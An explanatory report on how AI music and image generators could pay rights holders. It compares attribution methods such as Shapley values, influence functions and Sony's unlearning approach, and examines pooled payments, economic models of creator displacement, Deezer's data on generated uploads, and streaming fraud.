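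Wang and colleagues apply this to owners instead of single works. They score each combination of owners by comparing the log-probability of the output under a model trained on their material with its log-probability under a model trained only on public-domain material. Each owner's Shapley value, divided by the total, is that owner's share of the royalty. Owners whose material made the output less likely get zero.

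To test the scheme, Wang and colleagues trained an image model on a large art collection that excluded Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four painters' work. When a generated picture was in the style of one painter, that painter received the largest share, and when a prompt asked for a blend of styles, the painters involved shared the credit. In a similar test on logos, the right brand received the largest share. In a test on text, medical abstracts received the largest share for a generated medical abstract, while European Parliament proceedings, much of them in languages other than English, had a negative value.

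These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. Rembrandt and Monet have very different styles, and a simple similarity search might have given the same answers. For pictures that had nothing to do with the four painters, the shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues regard this as the right outcome because no painter gets a disproportionate share. But each share is a fraction of the total influence, so each painter still collects about a quarter of the royalty even if all four contributed almost nothing. A service could avoid this by shrinking the royalty along with the total influence, though it would then need another use for the remaining money.

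The number of models is a harder limit. Each combination of owners needs its own model, so four owners require 16 models and 20 owners require more than a million. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of combinations, but Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, each large enough to affect the result. The guitarist is a very small owner, and they warn that such an owner's share would be tiny and possibly noisy.

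In *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI*, Glinsky and Sokolsky (2024) avoid retraining by working from the prompt and the finished picture. For an image of a space shuttle "by Van Gogh", they separate the subject from the style. Van Gogh never painted a spacecraft, so the model's developer earns a large part of the reward for applying his style to a new subject. The method needs no access to the training data, but it depends on knowing whose style to look for, so it cannot identify anyone to pay for a request such as "quiet guitar music".

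### Estimating influence without retraining

An influence function is a statistical shortcut for estimating how an output would change if one training work had counted slightly more. It requires only the finished model.

In a model with just two parameters, predicting the guitar track better might mean raising the first by 2 and the second by 1, written as (2, 1). The changes that would improve the model's predictions of recordings A, B and C are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1). Multiplying each recording's numbers by the matching numbers for the track and adding the results gives scores of 6 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C. Training on A therefore made the model better at predicting the track, and training on C made it slightly worse.

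These scores ignore the rest of the training data, which may hold some parameters in place more firmly than others. If the first parameter is four times as hard to move, its part of each score shrinks to a quarter. A then scores 1.5, B scores 2 and C scores 0.5, so B overtakes A. In general:

influence ≈ g(track) · H⁻¹ · g(work)

Here g is the gradient, the list of helpful changes, and H is the Hessian, a table of how strongly the training data constrain the parameters. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a model with 3.3 billion parameters would need a table of about 11 billion billion numbers. Practical methods such as TRAK and LoGra therefore compress the gradients and approximate the table. They can store each work's compressed gradient and reuse it for every new song, which takes far less computation than retraining, but each approximation adds error.

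### Generative Content ID

Deng and colleagues tested how large that error is. They named their scheme Generative Content ID, after YouTube's system, and tried it on two models that generate musical notes rather than audio. They trained one on 5,000 excerpts of mostly classical piano music and the other on 28,000 pop songs transcribed by users of a music-theory site. The first model generated 178 pieces and the second generated 500.

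Deng and colleagues could not retrain the models once for every work left out, so they removed random groups of works, retrained, and measured how much less likely each generated piece became. They compared this drop with the total influence score estimated for the removed group, using rank correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With LoGra's estimates, the correlation was 0.354 for the piano model and 0.410 for the pop model. TRAK's estimates gave slightly lower correlations for both.

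Deng and colleagues call this correlation of 0.41 reasonably high. If both rankings follow a bell curve, it means that LoGra puts the more influential of two groups of works first about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even a perfect method would score below 1 on this test, because retraining is somewhat random. Still, a label would have good reason to query a royalty statement with this level of accuracy.

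Similarity measures did much worse. On the pop model, two general audio measures and one that compares melodies had correlations with the retraining results of between 0.014 and 0.068, so a training song's resemblance to the output was almost no guide to how much the model needed it. The exceptions were the few most influential works, which also sounded the most similar, both to the software and to listeners in a small study. Matching and attribution therefore give much the same answer for near-copies but different answers for blended outputs, which are the reason for using attribution.

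Some works scored high for influence on a generated piece even though they sounded unlike it. When Deng and colleagues removed these "hidden influencers" from the training data and retrained the model, it became worse at predicting the piece than when they removed the same number of works at random. A scheme that paid by resemblance would pay those composers nothing. Other works resembled the outputs but had a strongly negative influence, so paying their composers for the resemblance would be hard to justify.

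### From scores to payments

Turning scores into payments requires deciding how many works to pay and how steeply the payments should fall. Deng and colleagues simulated three rules for the 500 generated pop pieces. An equal split pays each of the top works the same, a proportional split pays in proportion to the scores, and rank weighting pays the second work half as much as the first, the third one-third as much, and so on. The table gives the share of all royalties that went to the top 1% of training pieces.

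| Works paid per generated song | Equal split | Proportional to score | Rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

When 500 works were paid per song, the top 1% of works received 2.6% of the money under equal splits and 10.8% under rank weighting, using the same influence scores. Negotiators can therefore roughly quadruple the income of the most influential works by choosing rank weighting over equal splits.

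The first row is unequal partly because 500 songs that each pay one work can pay at most 500 of the 28,000 works. The simulation also assumes that every work has a different owner. A real catalogue owner could hold thousands of the top works, so payments to owners might be more concentrated than the table suggests.

In the running example, splitting 1.5 cents equally among 500 works gives each 0.003 cents. A recording would have to rank among the top 500 for more than 33,000 generated songs to earn a dollar. Under rank weighting, the top work would earn about 0.22 cents and the last about 0.0004 cents.

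### Works that influence almost everything

Researchers have repeatedly found that a few training works get high attribution scores for nearly every output, whatever the user asked for. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, measured how much of the scores this effect accounts for. They trained four audio music generators further on 30,000 ten-second clips from 10,000 tracks, generated 480 outputs in 12 genres, and applied six attribution methods and three variants.

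The method splits each influence score into parts. Suppose a recording scores 7, 5, 3 and 1 for four outputs, and the first two outputs belong to one group with similar scores and the last two to another. The recording's average score is 4 over all four outputs and 6 over the first group, which is 2 higher. Its score for the first output is 1 higher than the group's average. The score of 7 therefore consists of 4 for influence on everything, 2 for influence on the group and only 1 for influence on that output.

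The size of the common part depended on the method. It made up 11% to 65% of the variation in scores for the simplest methods, which multiply gradients without correcting for the Hessian, and 1% to 4% for TRAK. Chance would produce 0.2%. Two services with the same model and the same songs could therefore pay very different sums for the same few recordings if they had licensed different methods.

Han and colleagues found that the common part has real effects. When they removed the 3,000 clips that scored highest on it and retrained the model, it became worse at predicting all of its outputs than when they removed 3,000 random clips. The same test showed that each of the other two parts affects the outputs it concerns. Recordings that improve all outputs have a fair claim to payment, but that claim seems to fit a regular fee for training better than a share of the revenue from the cooking-video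 track. Separating the parts would let a contract pay for each on different terms.

Han and colleagues also compared the groups that emerge from the scores with genres. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre between 9% and 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The groups rarely matched conventional genres, which counts against dividing a pool by the genres in users' prompts, at least if the aim is for payment to follow influence.

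*ARIA* describes a more extreme version of the problem in a generator that builds sound in three stages, from overall content to fine detail. One attribution method gave nearly the same ranking for all 7,148 outputs on the middle stage, but not on the first. Another gave sensible results on the first stage but mostly repeated the same results on the last. Commercial systems such as Suno's also combine several models, and a diffusion model's attributions change from one step of noise removal to the next. A royalty contract would therefore have to specify which part of the system determines payment.

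### Sony's method and its price

Sony AI, the research arm of Sony, which also owns Sony Music, published the largest attribution study on music. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music. Their method reverses the leave-one-out question by making the model forget the generated song, with a penalty that discourages changes to the parameters that matter most for everything else. They then test how well the altered model predicts each training track and credit the song to the tracks whose predictions worsened most.

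Choi and colleagues first tested this on 40 training tracks for which they knew the correct answer, since making the model forget a track should worsen its performance on that track most. The method worked only after they corrected for silence. The model pads short recordings with silence to fill two minutes, and at first the method mostly made it forget the silence, so the correct track ranked about 6,600th on average. One fix made some clips of under ten seconds turn up repeatedly for unrelated songs, so they chose another.

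The researchers had no known answers for 16 generated songs, so they could only compare their scores with those of four other methods. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.56. The highest was with a method that also uses the model's internals, and the two methods that rely on external audio-analysis software reached 0.46 and 0.32.

A later Sony AI paper gives reason to doubt the approach. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on image models by retraining. They generated 20 pictures and, for each one, listed the 2% of training images that a method ranked highest. They removed all the listed images, up to 40% of the collection, trained one new model from scratch on the rest, and regenerated the pictures from the same random starting points. If a method is good,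 removing the images it picks changes the pictures far more than removing random ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the unlearning method that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music scored 0.51 to 0.55. The paper's new method scored 0.76 to 0.90, and the best influence-function method scored 0.72 to 0.79.

The older method might do better on music than on small pictures, since Choi and colleagues tuned it for their own model. But nobody has run the retraining test on Sony's music model, so the image results are the best available evidence. They suggest that the method did little better than choosing at random. Serrà and colleagues also found that almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images.

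Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into* (2026) estimated that attributing one song cost about $250. The paper by Choi and colleagues gives no price, but it supports the computing times behind that estimate. Making the model forget a song took about 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI processor, and scoring the 115,000 tracks took about five hours on eight of them. The scoring must be repeated for every song because each one produces a different altered model. That is roughly 40 processor-hours per song, so $250 assumes a little over $6 an hour. At $2 an hour, it would still cost about $80.

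The $250 cost is more than 16,000 times the 1.5 cents that the service sets aside for rights holders. Serrà and colleagues report that their newer method ran up to 2.9 times faster than the others they tested, which is far too small an improvement to close the gap.

Wang and colleagues suggest attributing a small sample of outputs and scaling up the result. A service that makes a million songs a day would set aside about $5.5 million a year at 1.5 cents a song. If it spent 5% of that on attribution, it could afford to analyze about 1,100 songs a year at $250 each. With ten million training tracks instead of 115,000, scoring would take 87 times as long, and the same budget would cover about a dozen songs a year. The service could save money by scoring only the tracks that sound similar to the output, but it would then miss tracks that influenced the output without sounding like it.

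Stored gradients are the more realistic route because they spread most of the work over every song the service makes. The most publicized method requires far too much computation to be practical, but that isn't true of every way to base payment on influence.

### Companies that sell attribution

Music companies are already acting before the research is settled. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* lists Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse as start-ups that promise to track influence inside the model. Others, including LANDR and Lemonaide, pool the money and divide it according to how much material each owner contributed to the training set, which requires no estimate of influence.

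Warner Music Group agreed on 10 June 2026 to buy Sureel, which will continue to operate as an independent platform (陳, 2026, *華納音樂買下Sureel，強化AI時代音樂版權追蹤*). Warner says that Sureel's technology creates an "AI DNA" for every work by breaking it into parts and traces how models use them. The same article cites Billboard's report that specialists disagree, with some doubting that anyone can determine one work's contribution among tens of millions.

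In July, Sureel AI and the distributor Symphonic announced that independent artists could choose to earn money from tracked uses of their music. A day later SOCAN, the Canadian collecting society, approved Musical AI as an attribution partner. Under that agreement, songwriters choose whether to let AI systems use their work, and Musical AI reports how much each work influenced an output. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) says these reports can be used in royalty calculations. Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) correctly presents payment as a later step.

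The studies above tested academic methods, so their error rates do not apply directly to Sureel or Musical AI, whose products could be better or worse. Songwriters need these firms to provide the results of a removal test on a model similar to the one generating the songs. A polished report for each output is not enough, because a method that returns the same training songs for every output could also produce one.

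Who owns the attribution system also matters. Sureel has long argued that an independent third party should handle attribution. If a generator used Sureel to divide money between Warner and Universal, Universal would probably want to inspect the calculation. The generator's operator also has a stake, because it may pay some catalogues a higher rate than others and would save money with a method that favoured the cheaper ones.

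### Whether a rough estimate is good enough

Supporters can reply that royalties have never been exact, since collecting societies often use samples to estimate what bars play. They can argue that paying the guitarist by a rough measure of influence is better than paying the guitarist nothing because a precise matcher finds no match.

The comparison with sampled airplay holds only if attribution errors also shrink as the sample grows. If a song accounts for 1% of all plays, a random sample of 10,000 plays will contain it about 100 times, give or take 10. A sample of a million will contain it about 10,000 times, give or take 100, so the error falls from 10% to 1%. But an attribution method that overrates very short clips will overrate them in the millionth song as much as in the first, so checking more songs makes its results more consistent without correcting this error.

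People also agreed on what a play was, but influence has no settled meaning. Methods for measuring it disagree about which works matter, and the usual measure is based on how likely the model was to produce exactly this track. But the person making the cooking video wanted pleasant guitar music and would have been just as happy with a different piece. A recording can therefore strongly affect which track the model produces without affecting whether the customer is satisfied.

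Most single works may have little effect of either kind. Serrà and colleagues found that a model retrained without a random 40% of its training images produced pictures strikingly similar to the original model's from the same starting points. If music models behave the same way, an exact measurement of the typical guitarist's effect would be very close to zero, and normalising the scores would base the guitarist's payment on the remaining noise.

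Serrà and colleagues found that averaging several methods improved attribution on the dataset where every method had performed poorly, but usually made it worse where their own method already did well.

The case for rough attribution is stronger for whole catalogues. When Wang and colleagues compared four painters with distinct styles, the shares were sensible, and if an owner has thousands of works, errors on single works should partly cancel out. A flamenco label and a heavy-metal label could perhaps use attribution to divide a pool between them, but nothing in the research yet supports using it to divide the flamenco label's part among its guitarists.

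Secrecy limits even that use, because the methods that passed any retraining test need the model's parameters and the training works. A licensed service could grant access to both, and Deng and colleagues want regulators to require that access. Without the developer's cooperation, Sony's fallback is to compare the generated song with existing music. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the technology could attribute, for example, 30% of a song to the Beatles and 10% to Queen, but Complete Music Update noted that the published method scores single tracks and does not produce percentages for artists. Deng and colleagues found near-zero correlations for similarity, which suggests that the fallback would be a poor guide to influence in blended outputs.

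Payment would also attract people who want to raise their scores. Wang and colleagues assume honest owners and leave cheating to later research. Under the Shapley value, an owner can gain by registering a copy under another name. In the earlier case of two identical recordings, each owner got 3 of the 6. With three copies, each copy earns 2, so the owner who registered twice gets 4. Someone who learned that short clips kept turning up in Sony's early trials could also upload thousands of them.

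Han and colleagues' work suggests a subtler way to game the payments. They found that a recording's influence across all outputs depends largely on whether its gradient points in the direction the outputs have in common. Someone with access to a similar open model could compose tracks whose gradients point that way and collect a small payment from almost every generated song. Pools that pay by streaming share face fake plays, but investigators can at least check those. Detecting a track built to score well would take the model, the attribution method and a lot of time.

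### A test before anyone pays

A fair test would start with a licensed collection from about 50 owners, some with thousands of tracks and others with ten, and a music model small enough to train many times. The organisers would remove each owner's whole catalogue in turn and retrain the model three times without it, for a total of about 150 training runs. They would also remove groups of owners with similar music, because removing those owners one at a time would hide what they contribute together. This would measure each owner's influence on, say, 1,000 generated songs.

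Attribution firms would then divide a hypothetical royalty for the same songs without seeing the measurements. The same test should include simple formulas, especially splitting the royalty by number of tracks or number of streams. If LoGra or Sureel's product predicts the measured shares only slightly better than a count of tracks, a collecting society should use the count, which costs almost nothing and which any songwriter can check.

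Repeatability needs a separate trial. The organisers could train a second model on the same music from a different random start, enter the same prompts, and see whether the payments change. If an owner's income halves because of the random start, the method isn't ready, whatever its average accuracy. They could also add duplicates, AI-generated tracks and ten-second clips to the collection and measure how much money is paid out for them.

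Results from 50 owners may not hold for a model trained on tens of millions of recordings, where each owner's effect is far smaller. Repeating the test with collections of several sizes would show how quickly accuracy falls as the number of works grows, and how small an owner can be before the payment is mostly noise. The collecting societies STIM and SOCAN could each make a published test of this kind a condition of approving an attribution company. STIM's licence already requires an approved company, and SOCAN has just approved one.

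## Who gets paid and whether people keep making new work

The last disputed question is whether payments from AI companies would keep people making new songs, pictures and books. A payment to the owner of an old catalogue is extra income from work that already exists. A guitarist deciding whether to record another album cares about what that album will earn, and generated music can reduce those earnings even if it copies no one's work.

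### What each rule encourages

| Rule | Owners of existing work | People making new work | Users | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block unless the owner agrees | Hold out for a good price | Avoid unwanted copies but still compete with new generated songs | Lose some lawful requests | License famous catalogues and skip small ones |
| Match and share revenue | Allow copies that earn more than they cost | Earn only if they register and a model copies them | Keep their songs | Save money when an output falls short of a match |
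| Pool or levy | Register as many works as possible | Receive a small, steady sum | Probably pay slightly more | Owe the same rate however much they copy |
| Filter near-copies and pay nothing else | License copies only | Earn nothing from blended outputs | Get the most choice | Spend money on filters and keep the rest |

Under matching, an AI company saves money by steering its outputs away from existing songs. Owners would welcome that if the new songs were different, but a company could save the same 1.5 cents by altering a copy until the detector missed it. A pool removes the incentive to evade the detector, but also any incentive to copy less.

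### Copyright, no copyright or damages afterwards

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) models an AI company that could train on the work of a vast number of creators. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality before knowing how much harm the AI will do. The harm is leakage, the probability that someone with the AI product can use it to get the creator's work without buying the work.

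In the model, a creator's profit is a quarter of the work's quality, reduced by the leakage. Without copyright protection, an expected leakage of 40% therefore cuts the return on quality by 40%, and the creator chooses a quality of 0.15 instead of 0.25. With full protection, quality stays at 0.25, but the threat of damages stops the company from training on the work at all. Having no copyright is better for society as a whole when:

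γ > L² / (2 × (1 − L))

Here L is the expected leakage and γ measures how much good training material lowers the company's costs. For free training to be the better option, γ has to exceed only about 0.006 at 10% leakage, but 0.13 at 40% and 1.6 at 80%. This condition is easy to meet if the AI rarely replaces the works it learned from.

A third rule does better than both. The company trains on everything, and once the harm is known, it pays creators who were badly affected the profit they lost. If every harmed creator qualifies, quality returns to 0.25 and the company still gets all its training material. The company will operate only if it earns enough to cover the damages.

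This is the most favourable theoretical result for paying instead of blocking, but it needs two things that current schemes lack. First, payment has to equal the lost profit, whereas the 1.5 cents in the earlier example is a share of what the user paid. Second, somebody has to know the harm to each creator, and the model assumes that everyone does. The model also leaves out competition from outputs that copy nothing, so it counts no harm from the cooking-video track.

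Gans assumes that AI companies and creators cannot negotiate in advance. An April 2024 version of the paper also covers an AI model built on the work of one identifiable owner, with whom the company can negotiate. Gans finds that copyright protection is better than none in that case, because the owner has to invest in the work before bargaining over it. Both cases now occur in music, where Suno could negotiate with Warner but could hardly have negotiated with every songwriter who has ten songs online.

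### When payment ends a creator's sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a site like Shutterstock that sells human work alongside pictures from its own AI. Two creators, say photographers, differ in quality, and customers differ in taste. A photograph suits some customers better than others, while the AI, trained on both photographers' work, can match anyone's taste exactly. The site sets one price for photographs and another for generated pictures. A photographer who cannot cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her.

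If the site pays nothing for the data, it has to keep the weaker photographer in business by holding the price of photographs low enough that her sales just cover her costs. If it shares its AI revenue with her, she will stay even if she sells no photographs, so the site raises their price and her customers switch to the AI.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, with quality scores of 0.4 and 0.7 and a 30% revenue share for photographers. Money is in arbitrary units.

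| | Before AI | AI, data unpaid | AI, data paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buying from the weaker photographer | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers buying from the stronger photographer | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying generated pictures | 0% | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Weaker photographer's income | 10 | 5 | 76 |
| Stronger photographer's income | 35 | 37 | 90 |
| Site's profit | 106 | 429 | 389 |
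| Customers' gain beyond the price they pay | 98 | 62 | 3 |

Payment raises the weaker photographer's income about fifteenfold, but she no longer makes any sales. Customers lose nearly all their gain, because photographs become expensive and the site charges AI users as much as they are willing to pay.

In this case the site earns less when it pays, so it would not do so voluntarily. According to Chaimanowong, the 2025 version of the paper found that paying nothing maximises the site's profit. The revised version finds this only when photographers' costs are low. When their costs are high, the site has to sell photographs very cheaply to keep the weaker photographer, and sharing AI revenue earns it more. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (2025) found that generative AI raised the platform's revenue by 47% in a simulated market, but overall welfare by only 21%.

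The photographers in the model decide whether to stay, but not how many new pictures to take, so the result is evidence that payment helps creators but much weaker evidence about whether they keep creating. In the unpaid case, the weaker photographer also makes sales because she can withdraw her data. She would have no such protection from a company that had already copied her pictures from the web. Suno told a court that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

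Two extensions weaken the result. If the AI is hard enough to steer, some customers go back to the weaker photographer. If the site pays according to how much each photographer's work improves the AI, it may pay her too little to stay.

### Bonuses and fixed fees

A site that wants to keep selling human work might not be able to tell it apart from generated work. Chaimanowong assumes that it can't, and that creators can either make work by hand at a cost or generate it for free. Generated work tends to cluster around whatever the AI model overproduces, leaving other tastes undersupplied.

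Suppose half the audience wants style A and half wants style B, but 75% of generated items are in style A. An item earns 1 unit when the supply of its style matches demand, and making one by hand costs 1 unit. If everybody generates, the paper's formula gives each A item 0.82 units and each B item 1.41. Making a B item by hand would leave 0.41 after costs, while generating an item costs nothing and earns 0.97 on average, so nobody works by hand.

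Chaimanowong's remedy is a fixed bonus for any item whose revenue passes a threshold. If the site adds 1 unit to every item that earns at least 1.2, about 13% of creators go back to making B items by hand, and B's share of the site rises from 25% to 35%. The site needs no AI detector, because only items in the styles the AI neglects earn enough to qualify.

The bonus is expensive in this example, though. Some generated items land in style B by luck, and about 63% of the bonus money goes to them. A site that keeps 45% of revenue would pay roughly 19 times as much in bonuses as it gained from the better variety. Chaimanowong shows that a well-chosen bonus can raise a site's profit, but each site would need to check its own numbers before promising one.

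Streaming services already use cruder thresholds. Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in a year, and Deezer pays a higher rate to artists with a minimum monthly audience. Both rules discourage spam, but they also disadvantage a guitarist with 300 listeners.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, compare royalties based on estimated influence with fixed fees. Noisy estimates add random swings to a musician's income, and most musicians would accept a little less in exchange for a fixed fee. The paper proposes a royalty rate equal to the estimate's accuracy (from 0 to 1) divided by the musician's aversion to risk. With an aversion of 2, an accuracy of 0.8 gives a rate of 40%, and an accuracy of 0.1 gives 5%.

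Zhang and colleagues measured the accuracy of existing attribution methods by removing whole catalogues from the training data, 22 for an audio generator and 100 for one that writes notes. The methods were too noisy to justify royalties, and fixed fees were best for nearly all the audio creators.

Another concern in their model is that the fee can shrink as more musicians sign. A musician will accept no less than she could earn by refusing. As others sign, the generator improves and takes some of her listeners, so she would earn less by refusing. If that amount drops from $10,000 to $8,000, the company can offer her $2,000 less.

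### Uploads, listening and income

There is much less data than theory on how creators have been affected so far. Chaimanowong cites a 2026 paper by Kim, Jin and Lee which found that creators who did not adopt generative AI lost the most attention from viewers, while some adopters used it to cut their production costs. The distributor Ditto Music found that 48% of musicians used AI to make music, fewer than in 2023, according to *Dream machine* (2026). Neither finding shows how many musicians earned less or stopped recording.

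The growth in generated music is easier to document. Deezer, a French streaming service, publishes the most regular figures. Generated tracks made up 28% of its daily uploads in autumn 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide, and 44% in April 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on the busiest days. *Dream machine* also cites a report that 56.9% of new independent songs in China are AI-generated.

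People listen to very little AI-generated music on Deezer. It accounts for 1% to 3% of plays, and the company says that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that proportion still holds, real listening to it makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays.

Deezer's figure may be lower than other services' because it keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations. It has also begun deleting tracks that fraudsters promote with fake plays and tracks that nobody has played for six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported in July.

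Listeners may not notice when they are playing AI-generated music. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully generated music. Yet nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October brought at least one such track with them (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Because one track in a library of hundreds is enough to count, generated music could still make up a tiny share of plays.

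Deezer also quotes a forecast by a consultancy and CISAC, the confederation of collecting societies, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. Streaming could account for much of that only if generated music became far more popular within two years. Losses could come sooner in music that listeners don't choose, such as background music for advertisements, which Deezer's figures do not cover.

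### The sum for a million-dollar pool

Streaming services generally pool subscribers' money and divide it by plays. The entertainment lawyer Krystle Delgado told NPR that generated music will eventually drown out human music "just by simple math", but uploads affect how the money is divided only if people or bots play them.

If generated tracks get 10% of the plays in a $1,000,000 pool, they earn $100,000 and human makers get the remaining $900,000. This can happen even if nobody plays less human music. If a subscriber leaves generated piano music on all night, the number of plays goes up but the subscription price doesn't, so every play earns less.

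If the generator's licence passes 30% of the $100,000 back to human makers, they get $30,000 and are still $70,000 short. They then receive 93% of the pool, so it would have to grow by about 7.5%, to $1,000,000 / 0.93, or about $1,075,000, to make up the shortfall. That growth would have to come from a source such as people who subscribe because generated music is available. If generated tracks took only 3% of plays, growth of 2.1% would be enough.

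A generator can also pay owners from its own subscription revenue. In the earlier illustration, 30% of Suno's revenue came to $90 million a year. Streaming brings the recording industry more than $20 billion a year worldwide, so $90 million would replace a loss of about 0.45%. That is roughly the upper end of the share of Deezer plays that come from real listening to generated music today. These payments could cover the present damage to streaming income, but would cover less than a twentieth of the damage if generated music reached 10% of plays.

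Songs made in a walled garden such as Udio never enter the streaming pool. The $1,000,000 therefore stays with human makers, however many hours subscribers spend making songs there, as long as they keep paying for Spotify or Deezer. Some may cancel, though. A streaming service passes on about $7 of a $10 subscription to rights owners. If the walled garden passes on $3 of its own $10 subscription, owners gain as long as fewer than three in seven of its subscribers cancel their streaming service.

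That calculation leaves out people who would have used an open generator anyway. A walled garden does not stop users from downloading and publishing songs made with unlicensed models.

### Why streaming fraud pays

In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged a musician, Michael Smith, with using bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, he collected more than $10 million in royalties. He had calculated that 1,040 accounts each playing 636 songs a day would earn about $3,300 a day, at half a cent a play. Generated music was useful because a billion plays look much less suspicious spread over a huge catalogue than concentrated on one song.

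His calculation comes to about $95 a month for each account. An individual subscription costs about $10, so the other $85 comes from everyone else's subscriptions. A service could remove most of the profit by dividing each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber plays, because a bot could then never earn more than its own account had paid in.

Matching would not catch this fraud, because the songs need not resemble anyone's work. Sharing revenue with owners would help little, since the fraudster could keep the rest. Deezer instead tries to detect the fake plays and excludes them from royalty calculations, which protects human artists as long as the detection works.

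### From the label to the artist

The models by Gans and by Luo and colleagues treat the copyright owner and the creator as the same person. In music they are usually different, and whether a payment reaches anyone who might write another song depends on the contract between them.

Suppose an AI company pays a label $1,000 for one artist's recordings. Britain's competition regulator put the average royalty rate in major labels' contracts at about 23% in 2021, which would give the artist $230. If the artist still owed the label for an advance, the label would put the $230 towards that debt instead. A lump sum for a whole catalogue is harder to divide, because contracts may not specify how to share money that the label did not earn from any particular recording.

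The law can set a different split. When satellite and internet radio stations in the United States pay for recordings under the statutory licence, half the money goes to the owner, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and singers. A collecting body pays the artists directly, so the label cannot deduct what they owe it. From the same $1,000, the featured artist would get $450.

How much money reaches creators depends on the terms of each deal. The Anthropic settlement splits payments for ordinary trade books equally between author and publisher by default, so an author gets $1,500 of the $3,000 for a book, before lawyers' fees. For music, the closest precedent is the labels' Spotify shares. Warner sold its stake for about $500 million in 2018 and passed roughly a quarter of that to artists.

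The terms of the AI music deals are secret, so it is unclear whether a guitarist signed to Warner will get anything from Suno beyond his existing royalty rate. Ron Gubitz's Music Artists Coalition is asking for transparency as well as consent and fair pay, according to NPR.

### Does payment sustain new work or make copying cheap?

Supporters of payment predict that it will keep people creating. The sums in the earlier pool example are too small to make that likely for most musicians, since a songwriter with 50 songs received between $3.60 and $18 a year. American record sales also fell by about half in the decade and a half after the file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999, yet musicians released more and more recordings. Recording and distribution became much cheaper over the same years, so this does not prove that income has no effect on output. Generators are making production cheaper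 again, now including for people who can't play an instrument.

Who gets the money may matter more than the total. About three quarters of American listening is to music more than 18 months old. In the $1,000,000 example, recent releases would have earned about $250,000 and would lose $25,000 to generated tracks. If the $30,000 that comes back is divided according to plays, recent releases get only $7,500. If they got all of it, they would end up $5,000 ahead, and the owners of old catalogues would bear the loss. A scheme meant to encourage new work should probably divide the money this way, although the labels that negotiate these deals own the old catalogues and have a strong reason to resist.

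Opponents predict that a fixed payment will make infringement a cheap input. They are right when the payment is less than the harm, as with the earlier near-copy that a subscriber played fifty times instead of the original. The service paid 1.5 cents for at least 15 cents of damage, so it had no reason to prevent the copy. Under Gans's rule it would owe 15 cents, three times the price of the song, and would probably refuse the request or charge more.

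The licensed services have not behaved as opponents feared, at least so far. Suno retired its old models after licensing music and still refuses prompts that name an artist, while Udio stopped downloads. But music owners could refuse to sign those deals, and they used that power to demand restrictions. The opponents' prediction is more worrying for a compulsory licence such as India's, where the company would pay a set percentage and owners could not ask for limits.

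### Works made to collect money

Any payment formula gives some people a reason to make work that the formula rewards. Whether they profit from this depends a lot on whose money funds the payments.

An owner could try to earn money by generating copies of their own song. With a paid account, each copy costs 5 cents and earns 1.5 cents, so the owner would lose money. With a free account, every copy would be profit, so a service would have to limit payments to outputs that somebody had paid for.

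Someone could also register a million generated tunes and wait for the detector to match them by mistake. At 5 cents each, the tunes would cost $50,000. In the earlier example of a service with a million outputs a day, about $5,400 a year goes to the wrong owners if the detector wrongly flags one lawful output in a thousand. Even someone who collected all of it would need about nine years to recover the cost. At one in a hundred, the total is about $54,000 a year, and the scheme could pay for itself in the first year. Registering more tunes would also produce more false matches, unless the service tightened its threshold.

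Pools are easier to exploit. With an equal split, the same million songs in the earlier example earned about $356,000, seven times what they cost. Reserving money for recent releases would attract the same people, because a generated song is always recent. Payments for training data have a less obvious version of this problem. If every contributor gets an equal share, as in Luo and colleagues' main model, a photographer earns as much from careless pictures as from good ones once the site has accepted her.

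### Measurements that would help

Deezer could answer part of the dilution question with a setting it has announced, which will let users exclude generated music from their searches by the end of 2026. It could switch the setting on for a random half of new accounts and see whether those subscribers played more human music, and whether they were more or less likely to cancel. The assignment should be random because people who choose the setting themselves already dislike generated music, so comparing them with other users would be misleading. A second trial would have to vary whether the service recommends generated tracks, because Deezer's present policy hides much of their possible effect.

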